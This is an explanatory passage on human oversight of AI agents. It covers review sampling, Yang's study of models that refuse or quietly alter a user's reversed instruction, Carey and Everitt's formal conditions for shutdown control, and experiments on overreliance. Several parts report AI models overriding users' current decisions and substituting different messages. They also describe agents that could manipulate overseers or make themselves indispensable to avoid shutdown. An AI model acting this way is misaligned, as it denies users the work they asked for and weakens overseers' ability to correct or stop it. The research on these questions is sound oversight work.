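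If the overseer reviews 100 of the 970 approvals at random, the sample will contain between one and two of those 15 mistakes on average. There is about a one in five chance that it will contain none, in which case the model will appear to have made no mistakes.

Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely gives better results. Suppose 200 of the approvals involve spending, deleting or a new recipient, and these contain 12 of the 15 mistakes. An overseer who reviews 80 of the 200 and 20 of the other 770 will find about five mistakes on average. Because each risky request had a 40% chance of review and each of the others about a 2.6% chance, the total can be estimated by weighting the mistakes:

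estimated mistakes = 2.5 × mistakes found among risky requests + 38.5 × mistakes found among the others

If the overseer finds a mistake among the routine requests, the large second weight makes the estimate unreliable. But the overseer still has to sample some of them, because a harmful request can look routine, as the invoice attachment did.

### When past choices override a new instruction

Forecasts based on past decisions can also fail because the person has changed their mind. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested how six language models respond when a user reverses course. Each model and a simulated executive first discussed removing an employee called Alex. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a message that contradicted the earlier conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back.

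Without the earlier conversation, the five models tested wrote all 130 messages requested. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 4 of 45, while GPT-5.5 wrote all 45. In another scenario, the user decided to keep a company private after long preparations to sell its shares to the public, and asked for an email telling the board. The models faithfully reported this decision in 9 of 90 attempts. In 36 others, they wrote that the sale was only paused or postponed.

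Yang then tested what people do when an assistant substitutes a different message for the one they asked for. In an imaginary investment task, 360 people worked with a scripted assistant on a letter supporting a start-up. When the start-up's main backer withdrew most of the money, all 360 chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Some got one, while others got a letter that only suspended the investment, with nothing to mark the change. The table shows these two groups and a third whose assistant first asked whether they wanted its opinion.

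| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 53 of 60 | 0 | 7 |
| Wrote a suspension letter instead | 7 of 60 | 45 | 8 |
| Asked whether they wanted its opinion first | 37 of 61 | 0 | 24 |

The substitution reduced the share who sent a cancellation letter from 88.3% to 11.7%. A log of completed tasks would barely show this change, because 86.7% of the second group still sent a letter. That group also rated the assistant no more likely to have questioned their decision than the first group did.

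Some people may have been content with the suspension. Of the 45 who sent that letter, 34 later said they wanted to suspend the investment and 11 said they wanted to cancel it. Many participants had no firm wish to cancel, since even in the group that received the right letter, 43% later said they preferred a suspension. Participants could request changes to the letter but not edit it. Their own money wasn't at stake, so they might read a real cancellation letter more closely.

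Yang recommends following a user's current instruction unless the user has authorised the assistant to hold them to an earlier one. One programmer had told an assistant not to write complete code because they wanted to learn. When they later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was pleased. Most past choices don't include that authorisation, so an assistant that predicts approvals should give a new instruction more weight than any number of old decisions.

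Checking whether users really mean a decision can also sway them. When the assistant gave its opinion first, the share of people who sent the letter fell by 28 percentage points, although everyone had already signed a statement withdrawing from the investment.

### Formal conditions for human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define mathematically what it takes for a person to stay in control of an AI agent. In their model, the agent first acts in a way that may affect what the overseer knows or wants. The overseer then decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent responds. The result has a value U for the person, where zero is neutral. They set three conditions:

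- Obedience: if the overseer requests a shutdown, the agent always shuts down.
- Vigilance: if continuing has a lower expected U than shutting down, given what the overseer can observe, the overseer requests a shutdown.
- Caution: the expected U of shutting down is at least zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that the expected U is at least zero when the overseer is vigilant and the agent is obedient and cautious. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant overseer asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent complies. The result is therefore at least as good on average as stopping every time, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable. Caution also prevents the agent from making itself indispensable, for example by leaving a job in a state where stopping would do serious damage.

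Vigilance is the formal version of the requirement that the agent does not unduly influence the overseer. Suppose continuing is worth 10 in 80% of situations and −50 in the other 20%, shutting down is worth 0, and the overseer has enough information to tell the situations apart. The expected values are:

vigilant overseer: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

overseer who always lets the agent continue: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

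The agent obeys every instruction in both cases, but a stop button that always works does not protect someone the agent has persuaded never to press it.

But vigilance does not rule out all influence. An agent could change its overseer's mood, or talk the overseer into giving it more computing power, and still meet the conditions if the overseer requests a shutdown whenever one is needed. Vigilance also depends on what the overseer can see. An overseer who sees only a file name and can't tell good requests from bad ones has to judge them all by their average. With better information, the overseer can stop the bad requests and let the others continue.

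Carey and Everitt also analyse agents that decide for themselves when to shut down. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever it should, whatever the overseer says. An agent that perfectly predicted what is good for the overseer would be shutdown aligned, and if it were cautious, its expected U would also be at least zero. But such an agent could manipulate the overseer, do the opposite of the resulting instruction, and still reach a good result. If the overseer came to care about being obeyed, the same behaviour would work against what they want.

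Obedience and vigilance together protect the overseer against this. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meets these two conditions exactly when it does at least as well as it would by shutting down, under every change in the overseer's wishes and behaviour that leaves the overseer vigilant. Shutdown alignment gives no such guarantee. Yang's investors, for example, had supported the start-up, and a forecast based on that support would have been wrong when they decided to leave.

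Another of their theorems supports asking the overseer in uncertain cases as well as at random. It applies to a cautious agent that can reliably shut itself down but does not always do so. If the agent is unsure what the person values, the only way it can be sure of stopping when it should is to let a vigilant person decide and then obey.

No existing method guarantees all these conditions in general. Vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the person, and a designer who could specify that would hardly need an overseer. The theorem also requires the overseer to be vigilant every time, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The definitions are more useful as a target, because designers can use them to measure how often overseers stop an agent when they should, rather than how often they feel in control.

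### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Several obvious ways to keep an overseer's judgement independent have worked poorly or only partly. Warnings did not stop biased text from shifting people's opinions. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own permission rules blocked fewer excess actions than people who approved each action individually. A cap on reliance limits how many decisions follow the assistant's advice, but it does not make the overseer more careful with the remaining decisions.

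Another approach is to make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the most carbohydrate-rich ingredient. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis picked the right ingredient.

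| What people saw | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after deciding, waiting or clicking | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, an immediate suggestion lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points compared with no AI. The extra step cut that loss by almost half, to 22 points, while keeping the overall benefit of the AI. People still followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, down from 64%. The three kinds of step did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting.

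The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding mental work. The extra step also made the system seem more complex. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 approvals would add more than eight hours, so the wait makes more sense for a few important or randomly chosen requests.

Such steps do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, and three such steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The same paper cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. An overseer can quickly check whether an email has the right recipient, but tracing how an agent built an attachment may take longer than making a new one.

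People can also be prompted to question an agent's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a test in which people identify an assumption behind one step of an AI's plan, or consider what would happen if an important step failed. Only some of the plans contain a deliberate error. The test needs sound plans too, because without them a prompt that made people reject every plan would look like a success.

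### Stating consequences and withholding forecasts

Better evidence on overseeing agents in particular supports requests that state the combined effect of an action. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, these requests cut unsafe approvals from 55.0% with a short description to 24.2%, but doubled the time per decision. People also answered 81.7% of questions about the situation correctly, compared with 57.1%, but their average rating of the mental workload rose from 27 to 43 out of 100. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the statement worked no better than an ordinary log of the same facts, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either one.

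The statement also has to be right. In a separate test, the software that produces it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If people approved the violations it missed as often as they did with a short description, they would approve about 28% of all unsafe requests:

0.892 × 24.2% + 0.108 × 55.0% ≈ 28%

People might do worse than that if the statement wrongly reassured them. When the software blocked actions itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent also completed slightly less of its legitimate work.

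Nobody seems to have directly tested whether withholding forecasts on random occasions protects an overseer's judgement. The closest evidence comes from the meal experiment. On the questions the AI got wrong, the group without AI was right 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. A wrong suggestion can therefore lead people to miss a good deal that they would otherwise notice. But the group without AI also did worse overall, so withholding a forecast has a downside when the forecast would have been right.

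Withholding the forecast for one decision protects only that decision from its influence. Decisions made without a forecast can also help measure how much forecasts influence those made with one, provided there are enough harmful requests. In the example of 1,000 requests, withholding the forecast for a random tenth would cover only about five harmful ones, too few to tell a careful overseer from a hurried one.

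Developers could add harmless test requests that look dangerous, like the command Anthropic showed its testers. Suppose an overseer sees 50 of them with a forecast of approval and refuses 30, then sees 50 without one and refuses 45. The refusal rates differ by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. If the overseer refused only 30 in both cases, the forecast would probably not be the main problem, and more time or clearer requests would be more likely to help.
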